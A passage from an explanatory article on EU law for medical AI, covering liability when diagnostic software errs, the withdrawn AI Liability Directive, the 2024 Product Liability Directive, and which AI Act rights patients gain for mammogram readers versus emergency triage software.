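No rule in the draft dealt with bribery or false claims in a grant application. The company had also invented a communications director, who answered journalists' emails and had more than 500 contacts on LinkedIn. Her photograph may have been made with AI, and Niemiec suggests that the draft's duty to label deepfakes would have applied. That is doubtful, because Article 52 covered images that resemble "existing persons", and the photograph apparently did not show a real person.

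Doctors, former employees and journalists exposed the product, but the draft gave none of them a formal way to report it to the authorities. Legislators later extended EU whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the AI Act.

### Who pays when the software is wrong?

The draft contained no rules on compensation. The Commission said in the memorandum that separate initiatives on liability would follow, and in September 2022 it proposed a directive on AI liability.

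The directive was meant to help people who could not prove what an AI system had done to them. In an invented example, cancer-detection software normally finds 90 of 100 cancers, but after a careless update it finds only 80 of those 90. It now misses cancer in 20 women, 10 of whom it would have missed anyway. For each of the 20, there is only a 50% chance that the update caused the miss, which is not enough for a court that requires the cause to be proved more likely than not.

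According to Holmberg's *AI in Healthcare and the Liability Vacuum in EU Law*, a court would have presumed the missing link if the company had breached a duty of care, the breach was a reasonable explanation for the software's output, and the patient showed that the output harmed her. The woman in the example would still have had to prove that the late diagnosis made her illness worse, but not that the old version would have found her cancer.

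The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive because it foresaw no agreement. Axel Voss, who was handling the directive in the European Parliament, accused the Commission of giving in to large technology companies.

Patients still have the revised Product Liability Directive of 2024, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly includes software, and injured people do not have to prove that the manufacturer was negligent. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. If a defect is still too complex to prove, they can presume it once the patient has shown that it is likely. Holmberg objects that courts in different countries may disagree about what is too complex, and that manufacturers may then sell only where their risk is lower. Disagreement between courts is a realistic concern, but it seems less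 likely that manufacturers would withdraw, since few companies would give up a large national market over a rule of evidence.

The draft's rules on logs could have made such cases easier to decide. If the log identifies the version that analysed the woman's scan, and the hospital has kept the scan, an expert can test whether the previous version detects the cancer in it. Under the directive, courts must also presume that a product is defective if it breached mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the injury in question. From August 2028, a breach of the AI Act's data or accuracy requirements could therefore help a patient to win, unless legislators remove those requirements for medical devices.

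None of this settles how to divide the blame between a manufacturer and a radiologist who trusted its product. Aldhafeeri lists this as an unresolved question in radiology, particularly when an approved tool misses an abnormality. Claims against hospitals and doctors depend on national law. Sweden's patient insurance, for example, covers injuries from faulty medical equipment without requiring patients to prove negligence.

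### What the AI Act added

Legislators responded to much of this criticism, but mostly for the systems in Annex III. Medical devices are high-risk through Article 6(1) and Annex I instead, as Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains. The table compares software that reads mammograms with software that ranks emergency patients. The AI Act lists the patient-ranking software in Annex III, and it may also be a medical device.

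| Addition or duty in the AI Act | Mammogram reader | Emergency triage software |
|---|---|---|
| Right to complain to the market surveillance authority (Article 85) | Yes | Yes |
| Notice that AI makes or assists a decision about the person (Article 26(11)) | No | Probably |
| Explanation of a decision (Article 86) | No | Probably, if the decision has significant effects |
| Assessment of the effect on fundamental rights before use (Article 27) | No | Probably, if the hospital is public or provides a public service |
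| Entry in the EU database (Article 49) | No | Probably |

Anyone who believes that a company or hospital has breached the AI Act can complain to an authority under Article 85. This right is weaker than the right to complain under the GDPR, because the authority must take the complaint into account but does not have to give the person a decision.

The right to an explanation would have suited medicine well. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making* reproduces the wording, which requires the deployer to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies even when the AI did not decide alone, as when a doctor relies on software. AlgoSoc points out that it matters only where the GDPR does not already entitle someone to an explanation, and most patients have no such entitlement. But the right is limited to AI systems listed in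 Annex III, so a woman whom a hospital wrongly clears of cancer cannot use it, although a person whom an authority refuses a disability allowance on the basis of AI can. The European Commission's *Article 86* page shows that this limit survived the 2026 amendment.

Patients of a hospital that uses AI in medical devices have therefore gained one new right, the right to complain, and the pending reform of the MDR could remove it. *A Single Regulatory Framework for AI‑Enabled Medical Devices* (St John Lynch, Loughran and colleagues, 2026) describes moving the device regulations to Section B of Annex I as central to that reform. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, only a few articles apply to products covered by Section B, and Article 85, which grants the right to complain, is not one of them.
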